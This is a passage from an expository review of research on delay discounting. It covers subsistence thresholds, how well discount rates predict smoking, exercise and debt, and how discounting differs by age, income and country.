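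De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle based their 2023 model on a subsistence threshold, the minimum a person needs to avoid serious harm. Suppose a household needs $500 for food and rent this month and would lose its home if it fell short. It can have $60 today or $120 next month. With $450 in hand, it should take the $60, since the extra $60 next month won't make up for an eviction. With $600, it can safely wait for the $120.

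A household with only $300 will miss the rent whichever payment it chooses, so the threshold gives it no reason to take the $60. Impatience should therefore peak among households just short of the threshold, not among the very poorest. The household with $450 should be less impatient when choosing between $30 and $60, because $30 won't cover the rent. This is the reverse of the magnitude effect, so a threshold can explain some of the impatience of poor people but not the usual difference between large and small rewards.

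Waiting costs and subsistence thresholds explain the results from Mali and the weeks around payday much better than those from Denmark. The Danish participants received at most $64. Patience predicted wealth among those with plenty of cash, who didn't need the money to avoid eviction, but didn't reliably predict it among those with less than a month's income in liquid assets.

Epper and colleagues have a plausible explanation for this. Impatient people who have run out of savings and can't borrow have no way to get poorer, so they end up with similar wealth. But dividing people by their liquid assets also leaves less variation in wealth within the poorer group, which would weaken the association anyway.

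### Smoking, exercise and debt

The best evidence from outside the laboratory that k is a trait is that it predicts behaviour unrelated to the experimenter's payments. In 2008 Chabris and colleagues measured the discount rates of 555 people and compared them with habits such as smoking and exercise. The correlations with individual behaviours were no higher than .28, and many were close to zero. When they combined several behaviours into one score, the correlations rose to between .09 and .38.

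With a correlation of .28, someone who discounts more steeply than the median person has about a 59% chance of also being above the median for the behaviour. This is too weak to be much use in predicting whether a particular person smokes, but the discount rate still predicted behaviour at least as well as any other variable in the data, including age, sex and education.

Such correlations are respectable by the standards of personality research. Meier and Sprenger note that people's behaviour in two similar but distinct situations rarely correlates above .2 or .3. Whether someone smokes also depends on their friends, the price of cigarettes and whether they ever tried one. Many of these influences are specific to one habit and cancel out when researchers add several habits together, so a general disposition should show up more clearly in a combined score.

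Cohen and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and found that measures of time preference and self-control nearly always explain less than 5% of the variation in behaviour that involves a trade-off over time, which means a correlation below about .22. They expect better measurement to help only somewhat, because many other things affect such decisions. Noise in k is not the main reason these correlations are low. If a test has a reliability of .7, correcting for its errors raises a correlation of .22 only to .26.

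Shared circumstances could produce correlations of this size without an underlying trait. Someone who works two jobs and worries about bills may smoke to cope, have no time to exercise, and choose $50 today because a bill is due tomorrow. Their k would then predict their smoking and exercise, but a better-paid job might change all three.

Debt is weaker evidence than smoking or exercise, because people who owe money can save interest by taking the sooner payment. Impatience may have caused the debt, but k and debt would be correlated either way. To show that k comes first, researchers would have to measure it before people borrow or start smoking, and measure how short of money they were at the time.

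### Age and country

Differences between age groups are hard to separate from differences in income. Older adults discounted least in *Discounting of Delayed Rewards*, but other studies have not always found this pattern. *Time discounting over the lifespan*, a study of 123 people aged 19 to 89, found that the oldest people discounted most and the middle-aged least. In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, income predicted delay discounting but age did not. Wan and colleagues cite two recent meta-analyses in which older adults tended to discount delayed gains slightly less steeply than younger ones, an effect that one of the meta-analyses described as trivial.

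Wan and colleagues think these averages hide a real age difference among poorer people. In *Age-Related Differences in Delay Discounting* (2024), they found that among people with household incomes below $50,000, those aged 35 to 50 discounted more steeply than those aged 65 to 80. They found no such difference among people with incomes above $80,000. They explain this with a buffering hypothesis, in which a shortage of money causes distress, distress steepens discounting, and older people are less affected because they are emotionally steadier. In their study, the age difference among poorer people disappeared after adjustment for distress.

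Their larger 2026 study supports the pattern less clearly and offers almost no support for the explanation. Age again affected discounting in the lower and middle income groups but not in the highest. However, the effect of age did not differ significantly between income groups, so the contrast could be due to chance. Distress didn't reliably predict discounting, and the effects of age and income remained after adjusting for it.

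The results for older people also count against explaining k by the risk of death. Someone aged 71 has roughly a 30% chance of dying within ten years, according to the mortality figures that Tannira and Bettencourt use. Wan and colleagues asked about delays of up to ten years, and their oldest participants, whose average age was 71, still discounted less than the youngest. Some of these older participants may have expected their families to receive the money if they died. All these studies also compare different people at one time, so a difference between age groups may come from when they grew up.

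*Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* describes a much larger study, of 80,000 people in 76 countries, that also linked higher income to greater patience, both across countries and within them. Poor and rich countries also differ in inflation, interest rates and how reliably people keep their promises, and all of these could affect k. Meier and Sprenger cite a 2009 comparison that found little correlation between discount rates and inflation, but Krupka and Stephens found that the two rose together in the United States.

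National conditions such as inflation also can't easily explain why richer people are more patient than poorer people in the same country. Researchers could test whether k adjusts to new conditions, and how quickly, by following migrants from countries where savings often lose their value to countries where savings are safe.
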